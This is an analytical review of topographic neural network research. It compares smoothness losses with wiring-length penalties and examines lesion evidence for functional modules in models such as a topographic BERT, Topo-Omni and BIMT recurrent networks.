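For each token, attention computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and the sum of the products determines how much information passes between the two tokens. Binhuraib and colleagues placed the entries on a grid and replaced each query entry in this calculation with the sum of the entries around it.

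With three entries, for example, the query (q₁, q₂, q₃) becomes

(q₁ + q₂, q₂ + q₃, q₁ + q₃)

The query (4, 4, 1) becomes (8, 5, 5), while (4, −4, 1) becomes (0, −3, 5). The first two entries of the second query cancel, so the first entry of the key has no effect. Neighbouring query entries with opposite signs lose information in this way, which pushes training towards making neighbours similar.

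This step organises only the queries and keys. To organise the rest of the attention layer, Binhuraib and colleagues limited its output connections to short distances and initialised them with large positive weights. Preliminary experiments had shown that this initialisation was necessary, much as Blauch and colleagues' vision model needed restrictions on the signs of its connections.

Binhuraib and colleagues first tested one-layer models that judged whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy was 83% for an ordinary model, 81% with pooled queries and 75% with both changes. They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. It scored 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary version that also had a single attention head and 78.1 for one with several heads. Using a single head, which was meant to keep each layer's map in one piece, therefore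 accounts for more than 40% of the gap to the standard design.

The BERT model had smooth maps of preferences for animate over inanimate sentences and for concrete over abstract ones. Preferences related to grammar were weaker. Even where preferences were strong, the average activity for the two kinds of sentence was almost the same, so the maps show small differences on top of a shared pattern. A classifier could tell the kinds of sentence apart about as well from ordinary BERT's activity as from this model's, so locality seems to have changed where the information was more than how much there was.

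Binhuraib and colleagues compared the model with brain recordings from five people who each read 1,000 sentences. They found that the two strongest patterns shared by brain and model matched on sentences left out of the fitting, but that this match did not depend on topography.

Rathi and colleagues later gave this BERT model their noun and verb test. The model's Moran's I was 0.66 without blurring, higher than TopoLM's 0.48, yet only about 11% of its neurons had a statistically significant preference. A high Moran's I can therefore reflect general smoothness, just as a ring of identical neurons can have a high Q. The two models are only loosely comparable, though, because the BERT model had less training data and a different architecture. The BERT model's maps and TopoLM's clusters both come from comparing responses, without testing the effect of silencing neurons.

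### Topo-Omni: one sheet for vision, sound and language

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* describes Topo-Omni, the most recent of these models, from June 2026. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that processes video, sound and text, and fine-tuned it on 4,364 videos. They used the original model's captions as training targets, which kept the new model's behaviour close to the original's.

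Each transformer layer has its own section of the sheet, with successive layers next to each other. The vision and audio parts are side by side, with the language part above them. Neighbourhoods can cross these boundaries, so the spatial loss also applies across layers and across parts of the model.

The trainable projection onto the sheet is a matrix W, and its inverse converts the activity back before the next layer. Positions on the sheet can therefore be mixtures of the original neurons, which makes a smooth map much easier to achieve. Suppose two neurons have unrelated activities x₁ and x₂ with equal variance, and W produces the sheet values

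z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂

The correlation between z₁ and z₂ is 0.98. Both inputs can still be recovered exactly, since x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and x₂ = 5(z₁ − z₂), so the next layer receives what it would have received without the sheet. In principle, W alone could therefore produce a smooth map without changing what the network computes.

This makes it less surprising that the map did not measurably reduce performance. Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of questions correctly on OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text. The same model fine-tuned without the spatial loss scored 43.7%, and the original model scored 43.4%. Predictions of human brain activity were also nearly identical for all three.

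The researchers looked for regions using videos, sounds and texts that neuroscientists use to locate areas in the brain. The vision part had regions that responded more strongly to faces, bodies, scenes, objects or written words. The audio part had regions for speech and voices, and a map of which sound frequencies each location responded to most strongly. The language part had networks that responded more strongly to sentences, difficult arithmetic, or questions about what other people believe.

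Some of these preferences were slight. The average response to faces was 0.36 standard deviations higher than to other stimuli. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen face produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen other stimulus only about 60% of the time. The preference for sentences was much stronger, at 1.39 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 84% of the time. The face region's responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area, but a version without the spatial loss matched human responses about as well, so the spatial loss mainly explains where the responses are on the sheet.

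The researchers also used the model to propose new brain areas. They grouped video clips by meaning with another model and used Topo-Omni's responses to decide which groups to keep. They then checked fMRI recordings from 83 people watching the same clips. Two groups, animals and natural landscapes, produced clusters of activity in the right prefrontal cortex that the researchers believe were previously unknown. This evidence is correlational and comes from a single dataset.

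For the known visual categories, they also intervened on the model. They computed a "face direction" by subtracting the average activity for all other categories from the average activity for faces. They then changed the activity of the most face-selective positions along this direction while the model identified images.

Moving 15% of these positions toward faces made the model report a face for nearly every image. Moving the top 10% in the opposite direction nearly eliminated face identification but left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the body, scene and object regions had only a small effect on face identification. Driving those regions biased the model's answers much less than driving the face region.

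This is the only direct test of a cluster's function among these four projects, and the effect was more selective than in Blauch and colleagues' vision model, where silencing the face patch also impaired other abilities. However, Blauch and colleagues removed all the activity of the chosen neurons, whereas here the researchers shifted activity along the direction that separates faces from everything else. Such a shift could harm face recognition most even if the same positions also carried information about bodies and scenes. The researchers acknowledge that similar interventions are possible in models without a map. Testing whether the spatial loss helped separate the abilities would require applying the same shift to the version fine-tuned without that loss.

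## Charging for length compared with rewarding similar neighbours

Researchers often present smoothness losses as an indirect way to shorten wiring. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, for example, calls its loss a "differentiable proxy" for minimising wiring cost. Lee and DiCarlo made the same substitution in 2019. They reasoned that the more alike two neurons' responses are, the closer together the neurons should sit to keep wiring short, so they put response similarity into the loss and left the connections out. If they are right, results from topographic vision and language models also tell us about length penalties. The argument has three premises:

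- Neurons that respond alike tend to be connected to each other, or to share inputs and targets.
- Such neurons need less wire when they are close together.
- A smoothness loss makes neurons that are close together respond alike.

The conclusion is that a smoothness loss lowers wiring cost.

### Which neurons connect

The argument comes from neuroscience. In *Maps in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) imagine scrambling the neurons of a cortical area while keeping all their connections. The area would compute exactly what it did before, as an artificial layer does when we reorder its neurons. Only the length of the wires would change, leaving aside chemicals that diffuse between neurons. They conclude that evolution could have selected maps only because maps save wire.

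Whether a smooth map does save wire depends on which neurons connect. Many neurons in V1 respond mainly to one eye, and in some species the neurons for each eye form stripes. Chklovskii and Koulakov explain the stripes with a simple model in which half the neurons on a grid belong to each eye and every neuron needs eight connections. On a square grid with neurons one unit apart, the shortest possible wiring per neuron is:

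| Connections each neuron needs | Checkerboard | Stripes two neurons wide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to its own eye's neurons, 4 to the other's | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| 5 to its own eye's neurons, 3 to the other's | 10.7 | 9.7 |

On the checkerboard, a neuron's four nearest neighbours belong to the other eye and its four diagonal neighbours belong to its own. If each neuron must connect to four of each kind, this finest possible mixing uses the least wire. Stripes use less wire once each neuron needs five partners from its own eye and three from the other.

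The same reasoning applies to orientation maps. A completely smooth map needs the least wiring when neurons have a strong preference for partners with similar angles. A weaker preference produces pinwheels, and no preference produces the salt-and-pepper layout found in rodent V1. The theory also predicts that stripes break up into patches where one eye's share of the neurons drops below 40%, as they do in the macaque.

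Artificial networks need not preferentially connect similar units. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) says that without a theory of what the neurons compute, we have "no sense of what should wire to what", though it considers it reasonable to assume that cells with similar receptive fields are tightly connected. In *Wiring Minimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Obeid minimised total wire length in deep networks with different kinds of connection. Networks with only feedforward connections typically formed a single map of the visual field, and sometimes none. Several maps appeared only when there were enough connections within layers.

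Wiring length gives less reason to place two neurons together when they share inputs than when they are connected to each other. Suppose an input is at position 0 and two neurons both receive it at around position 10. Their separate connections have a total length of about 20, and the total would be the same if one neuron moved to −10. In a brain, one axon could run most of the way to both neurons and then branch, for a total of little more than 10. Chklovskii and Koulakov describe an earlier calculation by Mitchison in which eye stripes could save wire if an axon's branches were as thick as its trunk, but not if the branches divided the trunk's cross-section between them. In their own model, which has looser rules about which neurons connect, the stripes save wire even when the branches divide the cross-section. An artificial network's wiring cost counts every connection separately, so sharing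 a route doesn't reduce it. Neurons with the same inputs may still end up together, but only because each has the lowest wiring cost near its inputs.

Those inputs may be scattered. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) arranged the responses of trained networks on a sheet so that similar features lay close together. The maps for vision, touch and hearing were orderly, and each unit drew on a small region of the input. The maps for smell and for memory of relations between things were fractured, and units drew on widely distributed inputs. Neighbouring points in an image tend to carry related signals, whereas the simulated smell receptors had no such spatial order. Grouping similar neurons is therefore much more likely to shorten wires in a vision model than in a network whose inputs have no natural layout.

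### Wiring lengths in topographic models

Margalit and colleagues provide the main measurement of wiring in a network trained for smoothness. They chose smoothness because shared filters make it hard to penalise wiring directly, and they estimated the wiring between successive layers after training.

For each photograph, they picked the most active neurons in two successive layers (the top 5% in early layers and the top 1% in late ones). They then added imaginary fibres between the layers until the active neurons in the first layer were, on average, within a set distance of a fibre (0.9 millimetres in early layers and 10 in late ones). Finally, they paired the fibres' starting points and end points to minimise the total length. Since each layer has its own sheet, they had to assume that the two sheets lay side by side, and they averaged over four ways of joining them.

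As the weight on the spatial loss increased, total fibre length and accuracy both fell. The fibres were also shorter than in networks trained on labelled categories or with the earlier version of the loss. Margalit and colleagues suggest that a brain might likewise shorten its long-range wiring through a purely local pressure for smoothness, without measuring fibre length.

However, these fibres join neurons that are active together, whether or not the network has strong weights between them. Ten active neurons scattered over a sheet may need ten fibres, while ten in one cluster need only one. A loss that gathers similar neurons will therefore shorten the fibres almost automatically. The measurement's most doubtful premise is that neurons active together need a link. A stronger test would sum length times absolute weight over the network's actual connections.

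The evidence for length penalties is more direct. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* compared each network's wiring cost with the lowest and highest costs that rewiring could give. Spatial networks were wired more efficiently than networks without positions. Those with a distance cost were particularly efficient, as expected, since training had minimised nearly the same quantity. Smooth maps in brains are a less reliable sign of minimal wiring. Macaque cortex has such maps, but Kaiser and Hilgetag could shorten its wiring by rearranging its areas.

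### Smooth maps with long wires, rough maps with short ones

In Chklovskii and Koulakov's argument, the connections are given and evolution adjusts the neurons' positions. Topographic training usually fixes the positions and changes the units' responses instead, with a loss that doesn't require the connections to become shorter. It is therefore easy to construct a network whose responses vary perfectly smoothly across positions but whose connections are long.

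Suppose eight inputs are spaced evenly around a circle 10 units across, and the correlation between any two of their signals is 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance between them. A second circle of eight neurons sits one unit above the first, and each neuron copies one input with a weight of 1. If every neuron copies the input directly below it, the wiring cost is 8. If every neuron copies the input on the opposite side of the circle, each connection is about 10 units long and the cost is about 80. The second layer is equally smooth in both cases, because rotating the map half a turn doesn't change any distance within it. Margalit and colleagues' loss is exactly zero for both.

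Comparing weights instead of responses doesn't solve the problem, because moving the inputs changes the length of every connection but not the similarity between two neurons' lists of weights. TopoLM comes close to this situation. Its maps are smooth, but nothing keeps the connections between them short, because Rathi and colleagues shuffled the layout of every sheet separately to stop the model copying patterns.

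A network with low wiring cost can also have a map in which neighbouring neurons respond very differently. For example, four neurons might sit in a row, one unit apart. The first receives a signal x from outside, and each of the others receives its left neighbour's output with a weight of −1. If the neurons pass their inputs on unchanged, they respond with x, −x, x and −x. The three connections have a wiring cost of 3, the least possible for joining four neurons in a row, yet every neuron responds in the opposite way to its neighbours, so Moran's I is −1. Placing the two x neurons next to each other, and likewise the two −x neurons, would raise the wiring cost to at least 5.

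Minimizing wiring length can put neurons with different responses next to each other even when those responses are not opposite. On the checkerboard, each neuron connects to four neurons for each eye, and the layout with the least wiring puts neurons for different eyes next to each other.

Both cases may be uncommon. When nearby inputs carry related signals and each neuron reads a small region with mostly positive weights, as in Blauch and colleagues' vision model, short wiring and smooth maps should usually occur together. But this depends on the data and architecture, so researchers need to measure the wiring before they call a smoothness loss a proxy for it.

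### What happens to the weights

The two approaches treat unneeded connections differently. Suppose two neighbouring neurons read the same input, and the task alone would give them weights of 2 and 0, with the same squared task loss as in the earlier L1 example. A length penalty with λ = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the weight of 2 for every unit of distance. The smoothness loss is 0.25 times the squared difference between the two weights. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) uses such a loss, summed over adjacent neurons, in a vision transformer.

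| Penalty | Input 1 unit away | Input 5 units away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Length | 1.9 and 0 | 1.5 and 0 |
| Smoothness | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

The length penalty leaves the unneeded connection at zero. The smoothness loss gives it a weight of 0.5, even when the input is far away, because the neighbour uses that input. Total absolute weight stays at 2, so the wiring cost doesn't fall, and the number of connections doubles. A smoothness loss can still make a network easier to prune, since neighbours can replace each other, but it doesn't make the network sparse by itself.

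Smoothing also creates redundancy, since the second neuron in this example now partly duplicates the first. A length penalty grows with every copy of a connection, so it tends to remove duplicates unless the task benefits from them. Silencing a few neurons may therefore do much more damage in a sparse network than in a smooth one like the All-TNN, where neighbours provide a backup.

Swapping neurons' positions can lower either kind of loss, as it did in brain-inspired modular training and in Margalit and colleagues' preparation of their layout, but the best swaps for each may differ. In the chain of four neurons, grouping similar neurons improves smoothness but lengthens the wiring. Swapping two neurons in one layer also changes the length of their connections to the layers before and after it, while a smoothness loss computed on one sheet does not depend on where the neurons in those layers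 are.

A smooth map therefore doesn't show that training changed what a network computes. *TopoNets* distinguishes training with a topographic loss from rearranging the units of a trained model, which produces a map without changing the representations.

### Smooth maps without modules

A map can show modules only if it has boundaries between groups of neurons, but many smoothness losses penalise sharp boundaries more than gradual change. Suppose the weights for one input have to go from 0 at one end of a row of eleven neurons to 10 at the other. They can rise by 1 at every step, which these losses penalise less, or stay at 0 for part of the row and then jump straight to 10.

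| Loss summed over neighbouring pairs | Ten steps of 1 | One jump of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 10 | 100 |
| Absolute difference | 10 | 10 |

Squared differences penalise the sharp boundary ten times as much as the gradual slope, while absolute differences penalise both equally. Lu and colleagues' loss, which uses the angle between two neurons' weights, is also lower for a slope. Turning by 90 degrees in one step gives a penalty of 1, but nine steps of 10 degrees give a total of only 0.14.

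Margalit and colleagues' spatial loss, which compares similarity with distance, can penalise even ideal functional groups. Suppose four neurons lie in a row. The first two respond identically, as do the last two, but the two pairs are uncorrelated. The loss is then 0.32. It would be zero if there were no groups and the correlations declined with distance d as 1/(d + 1).

Training under such a loss can therefore produce a map in which preferences change gradually from one side to the other. Every neuron resembles its neighbours and distant neurons do different things, but the map has no clear boundaries. If we silenced a small region and moved the lesion gradually across the map, we would expect the damage to change gradually too. Clear boundaries have to come from the task or the data, for example if faces need features that are of little use for anything else.

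Margalit and colleagues identified patches by smoothing their maps of category preference, keeping only the places where the preference exceeded a threshold, and discarding patches smaller than 100 square millimetres or larger than 45 square centimetres. This procedure gives a patch a sharp outline even where the preference for faces, for example, changes gradually. The number and size of patches are useful for comparing models with brains measured in the same way, but they don't show that the preference itself has a sharp boundary.

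A length penalty doesn't favour boundaries between groups either, as the ring of identical neurons showed. But it can set connection weights to exactly zero, so if the task requires little communication between two groups, it can leave them unconnected.

### Smoothing responses or smoothing weights

When a network's inputs are correlated, neurons with similar weights don't necessarily have similar responses, or vice versa. Suppose a layer has two inputs that always carry the same signal x. Neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both respond with x, so their responses correlate perfectly although their weights are at right angles. Neurons with weights (1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1) respond with 0.1x and −0.1x, which are exactly opposite, although the angle between their weights is only about 6 degrees.

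A loss on responses depends on the training data, and a network can satisfy it without giving neighbours similar wiring. A loss on weights directly encourages neighbours to use the same inputs in the same way, which is closer to the idea of shared wiring, but it doesn't account for the relationships between the inputs.

Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, compared rewarding neighbouring neurons for similar weights with rewarding them for similar responses in small convolutional networks. Some networks classified MNIST digits, and others classified small photographs of ten kinds of animal and object (CIFAR-10). The spatial loss applied only to the second-to-last layer, which had 121 neurons on an 11 × 11 grid. The loss for weights was the average straight-line distance between a neuron's list of incoming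 weights and those of its immediate neighbours, up to eight of them. The loss for responses was 1 minus the correlation between neighbours' responses. They trained ten networks at each of six loss strengths from 0.1 to 3, plus ten ordinary networks for comparison.

| | Ordinary | Smoothed responses | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 77–78% | 74–77% |
| Loss of accuracy with noisy output weights, MNIST | more than with smoothed weights | 10–20% | 5–10% |
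| Moran's I of activity on the grid | about 0 | negative | positive |
| Pairs with almost perfectly correlated responses, MNIST, strongest loss | | 21% | 12% |
| Same, CIFAR-10 | | 21% | 19% |
| Neurons that mainly track orientation, MNIST | over 50% | over 50% | about 40% |

Smoothing the weights reduced accuracy more than smoothing the responses did, but it made the networks more resistant to random noise in the weights between the grid and the output. On CIFAR-10, too, this noise reduced accuracy about twice as much in the networks with smoothed responses as in those with smoothed weights. The similarities between the ten categories' output weights were also more stable in the networks with smoothed weights.

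Part of this advantage may come from the scale of the weights. Halving all the incoming weights on the grid halves the distances between them, and therefore the loss. The network can compensate by doubling the outgoing weights, which are not included in the loss. If the added noise is the same size for every network, it then disturbs the answers half as much, even though the network computes the same function. The loss on responses creates no such incentive, because correlation does not depend on scale. Measuring the noise relative to the size of each network's output weights would show how much of the advantage remains.

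The evidence on noisy images is weaker. On MNIST, smoothing the weights generally made networks more robust than smoothing the responses did, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only at high noise levels. Truong and Hasson report that networks with smoothed weights matched or outperformed ordinary ones at the strongest setting, which is a less general advantage than their abstract suggests. They also expressed accuracy relative to each network's own accuracy on clean images, which had fallen most at the strongest setting.

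Smoothing the weights also made neurons silent for fewer images than in ordinary networks, and stronger smoothing reduced the number further. Stronger smoothing of responses made neurons silent for more images. Effective dimensionality fell as either loss grew stronger, and fell faster for weights, as we would expect if neighbours became more redundant. At the weakest setting, though, it was higher than in ordinary networks, which Truong and Hasson suggest may help explain a small gain in accuracy on MNIST at that setting.

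Surprisingly, smoothing the responses didn't produce smooth maps, and activity alternated between high and low, almost like stripes. On MNIST, neurons with similar responses were about as far apart as they would be on a randomly ordered grid. Truong and Hasson attribute this to a shortcut, in which the network makes some pairs almost perfectly correlated and leaves the rest unchanged. Correlation also ignores a neuron's average activity, so two neighbours can rise and fall together across images while one stays far more active than the other. That would make the map for any single image rough.

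Neither explanation accounts for the results at the weaker settings, where neighbours' responses were less correlated than in ordinary networks even though the loss was supposed to reward that correlation. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about this particular loss than about smoothing responses in general. When Truong and Hasson switched to a loss that compared the similarity of every pair of neurons on the grid with a target of 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance between them, similar neurons gathered into regions. They point out that such a loss makes local clusters almost inevitable, because it also penalises similar responses in distant neurons. It therefore discourages a network from forming two separate clusters for the same thing, even if that would help with the task.

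### Training with both penalties

No published experiment seems to have trained the same network with a length penalty and with a smoothness loss, separately or together. Margalit and colleagues trained for smoothness and then estimated wiring, while Blauch and colleagues trained for short wiring and then looked for smoothness. Their networks, training data and measures of wiring differ too much for a direct comparison.

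The two penalties might work well together. In the example with weights of 2 and 0, using both gives 1.4 and 0.4 if the input is one unit away, but 1 and 0 if it is five units away. Neighbours would then share nearby inputs and lose unneeded connections to distant ones. We can't tell from two weights whether a whole network would form modules, because the penalties also compete with the task.

To test the proxy argument, researchers could train identical networks with a wiring-cost penalty, a smoothness penalty or both, using the same positions, inputs and outputs. They would have to adjust the penalties until the networks were equally accurate, then measure wiring cost and smoothness in each. If smoothness is a good proxy, the smoothness penalty alone should lower wiring cost almost as much as penalising it directly.

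## Whether the modules do different jobs

Short connections and smooth maps tell us where neurons sit and how alike they are. A researcher who wants to inspect or delete one ability needs to know what a group of neurons contributes. Three claims about modules are easy to confuse:

- **Co-location:** neurons that respond alike sit close together.
- **Selective activity:** a module's activity varies during one task and hardly at all during the others.
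- **Selective damage:** removing the module destroys one ability and spares the rest.

A researcher could delete one ability only if silencing some set of neurons impaired that ability and spared the others. Those neurons wouldn't need to be near each other, since a program can silence scattered neurons as easily as neighbouring ones.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. Neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to several parts of the task, can still sit next to similar neurons, so co-location can occur without selective activity. Selective activity can also occur without selective damage. Suppose a module's activity varies only during colour judgments. If another group of neurons carries the same information, removing the module may do no harm. Or the module may have a steady output of 5 during shape judgments. Removing it then takes away an input that the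 next neurons were trained with, so shape judgments may fail too.

### Functional clusters on a sheet

*Growing Brains* contains the most careful test of co-location. Liu and colleagues applied brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) to a recurrent network whose 400 neurons formed a 20 × 20 grid on a square with sides of length 1. The penalty was the L1 norm of all weights and biases plus the wiring cost of the recurrent connections. With distance measured along the grid in the same units, each unit of recurrent weight between nearest neighbours added about 1.05 to the penalty, and each unit between opposite corners added about 2.9. As before, the program also swapped neurons.

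The network learned 20 short tasks modelled on animal experiments, and an extra input specified which task to do. Related tasks share steps, so an efficient network could use one group of neurons for each shared step.

Liu and colleagues calculated each neuron's task variance for each task, which is how much the neuron's activity varies across trials of that task. They then grouped neurons with similar profiles across the 20 tasks. About 100 neurons had enough variance to count as important, and they were mostly in the middle of the sheet.

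Liu and colleagues measured co-location by the share of isolated neurons and the average size of the clusters on the sheet. A neuron is isolated if none of its eight neighbours belongs to its functional cluster. Low values on both measures mean that similar neurons sit together.

Some neighbours will match by chance. If twelve equally large clusters were scattered at random over a fully occupied area, a neuron with eight neighbours would match none of them about half the time, since (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50. To find the chance level for each trained network, Liu and colleagues shuffled its important neurons 10,000 times. Shuffling only those neurons was a good choice because it preserved their crowding in the middle, which would make any cluster look compact.

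The BIMT network scored far below its shuffled versions on both measures. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty scored within the shuffled range. The same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons in a line, and when they trained networks with that arrangement on the 84 Mod-Cog tasks.

The result for L1 was almost inevitable, since an L1 penalty ignores where neurons sit on the sheet. An L1 network may divide its work just as well but have its clusters scattered. A useful further control would be to swap the neurons of a trained L1 network to shorten its wiring. If its clusters then came together, the length penalty would have changed the layout without adding any division of labour.

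Weights in the BIMT network generally fell with distance but had a second, smaller peak at about 0.6. Liu and colleagues think these longer connections probably join different modules.

They also compared error with the number of active neurons and with total wiring length. On the sheet, BIMT had a better trade-off than L1 by both measures. The number of neurons is the fairer comparison, since BIMT directly penalises length. On a line, BIMT only matched L1, both for the 20 tasks and for the 84 harder ones. The harder tasks can't explain the lost advantage, because it was already absent on the line with the original 20. The abstract's claim of superior performance therefore holds only for the sheet, though matching L1 while also producing an orderly layout is still a good result.

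Liu and colleagues describe the modules as functionally distinct but report no lesion experiments. Their evidence is the neurons' activity, which supports co-location and, to some degree, selective activity. They also suggest, but don't test, that anatomical modules would give a network lasting parts to reuse in future tasks.

Lesioning these networks might well have shown a division of labour, but such a division can arise without a length penalty. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, cite earlier work on ordinary recurrent networks that learned many tasks. Those networks also formed clusters, and lesioning a cluster mainly affected one set of related tasks.

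### Training sparse networks around a circle

Zhang and colleagues removed modules. Their networks had 131 recurrent units at fixed random positions around a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible recurrent connections. Every unit received the inputs and fed the outputs.

Training changed which connections existed while keeping their total number fixed. Zhang and colleagues used three methods for this:

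- Sparse evolutionary training removes the weakest connections after each pass through the data and adds the same number of new ones at random.
- Deep rewiring adds noise to the weights and replaces a connection when its weight changes sign. It also includes a pull toward zero that acts as an L1 penalty.
- Dynamic sparse reparameterization removes weights below a threshold, which it adjusts to keep the number of removals near a target. It gives more of the new connections to layers where more of the old ones survived.

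Zhang and colleagues added a wiring cost to the loss and made short connections more likely to grow than long ones. Connection length therefore affected the network in two ways, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

Because the number of connections is fixed, a higher Q can't be due to having fewer of them. Under deep rewiring, the networks without a wiring cost also had an L1 term, so this comparison is close to the matched control that most other experiments lack.

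The wiring cost improved accuracy in four types of recurrent network on three datasets: hand gestures, handwritten digits and human activities. Zhang and colleagues also report gains over ordinary L1 and squared-weight penalties. They suggest that distance reduces the number of arrangements that training has to search, partly by breaking the symmetry between interchangeable units.

They then varied the strength of the penalty from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² in gated recurrent units, which are recurrent networks that learn how much of their previous state to keep. The task was to recognise people's activities from body-worn sensors. As the penalty grew, accuracy tended to rise at first, then levelled off and fell. Q rose considerably, peaked near the penalties that gave the best accuracy, and fell under stronger ones.

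The fall in Q is surprising, because a stronger length penalty should make the wiring more local. Perhaps the penalty pushed so many weights toward zero that the program could no longer separate the connections worth keeping from the rest. Q and accuracy may peak together because both need a penalty strong enough to organise the network but weak enough to let it learn, so the shared peak doesn't mean that modules caused the better accuracy.

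Q is hard to interpret when the units are arranged in a circle. One of the networks had 1,500 recurrent connections, and Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for maximising Q divided it into four modules. If the same number of connections joined each unit only to its nearest neighbours around an evenly spaced circle, the earlier formula for rings would give a Q of 0.56 to 0.68, depending on how many connections ran in both directions. The best division would have five or six arcs, but four arcs would score almost as well as five if no connections ran both ways. We therefore can't tell from the wiring alone whether the four modules are more than arcs of a circle that happen to score well.

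### What happened when modules were missing

To test whether the modules do different jobs, Zhang and colleagues removed all the units in one module at a time, without retraining, and measured accuracy on each of seven categories of activity: lying, sitting, standing, walking, falling, "all" (probably on all fours) and "ground" (probably sitting on the ground).

Removing any one of modules 1, 2 and 3 nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise several activities, including walking. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about falling. They list it among these activities, but also write that removing module 1 or 2 did not harm the network's recognition of falling and could even improve it.

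With seven activities and only four modules, not every activity can have its own module, so damage to several activities is unsurprising. The activities are also seven possible answers to one question, from which the network picks the one with the highest score, rather than separate abilities, as recognising digits and recognising clothes might be.

Suppose a module adds 2 to the score for walking in every example. The table shows what happens when we remove it.

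| What the person is doing | Scores before: walking, falling | Scores after: walking, falling | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | Falling |
| Falling | 4, 6 | 2, 6 | Falling |

After the lesion, the network can no longer tell the walking and falling examples apart. The module looks like a specialist in walking because the network now gets walking wrong and falling right. A network that always answers "falling" would score 100% on falling and 0% on everything else, so an improvement after a lesion can come from biased answers. Counting how often the network wrongly answers "falling" would reveal this bias.

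### Two measures of uneven damage

Zhang and colleagues summarised the lesions with two scores. Let Δ(i, β) be the relative change in accuracy on activity i after the removal of module β. Their task variance measures how unevenly one lesion affects the activities:

σ²_task(β) = average over i of [Δ(i, β) − average over all activities]²

It shares only its name with Liu and colleagues' task variance, which measures activity and involves no lesions. Module variance measures how unevenly one activity depends on the modules:

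σ²_module(i) = average over β of [Δ(i, β) − average over all modules]²

Zhang and colleagues interpret a high task variance as a sign that the module is highly specialised for one activity. The formula doesn't support this. Suppose a lesion either destroys an activity completely or leaves it untouched:

| Activities destroyed, out of seven | σ_task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.49 |
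| 6 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0 |

A module whose removal destroys six activities gets the same score as one whose removal destroys only one, and the highest score goes to a module whose removal destroys about half of them. Module variance has a similar problem, because it is zero both when an activity survives every lesion and when every lesion ruins it, as would happen if the modules depended on each other completely. The modular-addition branches came close to this, since removing any one of them ruined most answers.

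Lesions had reliably more uneven effects in the networks with a wiring cost. Zhang and colleagues trained ten networks for each condition, and both scores were higher with the wiring cost than without it under all three rewiring methods. All six differences were significant at the 5% level, and three at the 0.1% level.

Lesion size could explain some or all of this difference. Zhang and colleagues note that networks without a wiring cost split into more modules when the algorithm maximises Q. Every network had 131 units, so the modules in these networks must have been smaller on average. Four equal modules would have about 33 units each, while ten would have about 13. If damage were proportional to the number of units removed, every loss of accuracy in the ten-module network would be about 40% as large as in the four-module network, and so would both σ scores, even if the modules were just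 as specialised. Zhang and colleagues mention no control for lesion size when they describe the experiment.

They conclude that the modules are relevant to the tasks and help with interpretation. The lesions support the first claim, because lesioning different modules clearly caused different damage. For interpretation, it would help more to know which activities depended on each module and whether the same pattern appeared in every trained network.

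Zhang and colleagues also placed units at the positions of 279 neurons in the roundworm and 177 in a sea squirt larva. At intermediate penalties, the networks performed well and their mix of short and long connections resembled the animals'. This comparison is of connection lengths, so it doesn't show what the units do.

### Soft boundaries between modules

The division of labour between modules can also be partial. Tanner and colleagues looked for boundaries between modules in recurrent networks of 100 neurons that had no length penalty. They applied a version of Q to the correlations between neurons' activities, so their modules are groups of neurons that tend to be active together.

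In one task, the network received two noisy signals and had to report which had the higher average. Tanner and colleagues found four modules. One became more active as evidence accumulated for signal 1, another became more active as it accumulated for signal 2, and the activity of the other two tracked a cue that marked the start and end of the trial.

When Tanner and colleagues cut the connections from the signal 1 module to the outputs, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on trials where signal 1 was higher, but stayed the same on trials where signal 2 was higher. Cutting the other module's outputs had the opposite effect. They consider this a relatively isolated effect.

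The lesion looks selective only if we treat the two kinds of trial as tests of separate abilities. Guessing would give 50% on each kind, so a score near 0% on one means that the network almost always answered "signal 2". This also explains why it did well on trials where that answer was right. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, overall accuracy is close to 50%, so the network can no longer compare the signals. The modules are real in the sense that each pushes toward one answer, but deleting one doesn't leave the other able to do half the task.

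In a second experiment, Tanner and colleagues lesioned connections inside the recurrent layer, this time defining the modules by the neurons' input weights. They removed up to 200 of a module's positive connections, strongest first, and then gave one of the two inputs a strong signal. On average across 100 trained networks, lesioning a module weakened the network's response to that module's signal and had little effect on its response to the other signal. Sometimes the lesion pushed the network further toward the other answer, so bias may explain part of this result too. Still, this is better evidence that the module boundaries matter, because the effect was gradual and came from removing connections within the module.

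They also lesioned neurons one at a time and compared the effects on the network's later activity. Neurons with correlated activity tended to have similar lesion effects. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.59 in a network that had to remember a "go" or "no-go" signal, and 0.26 in one that compared two signals. Similarity of activity therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in the similarity of lesion effects in the first network and 7% in the second, so measuring it is a poor substitute for lesioning.

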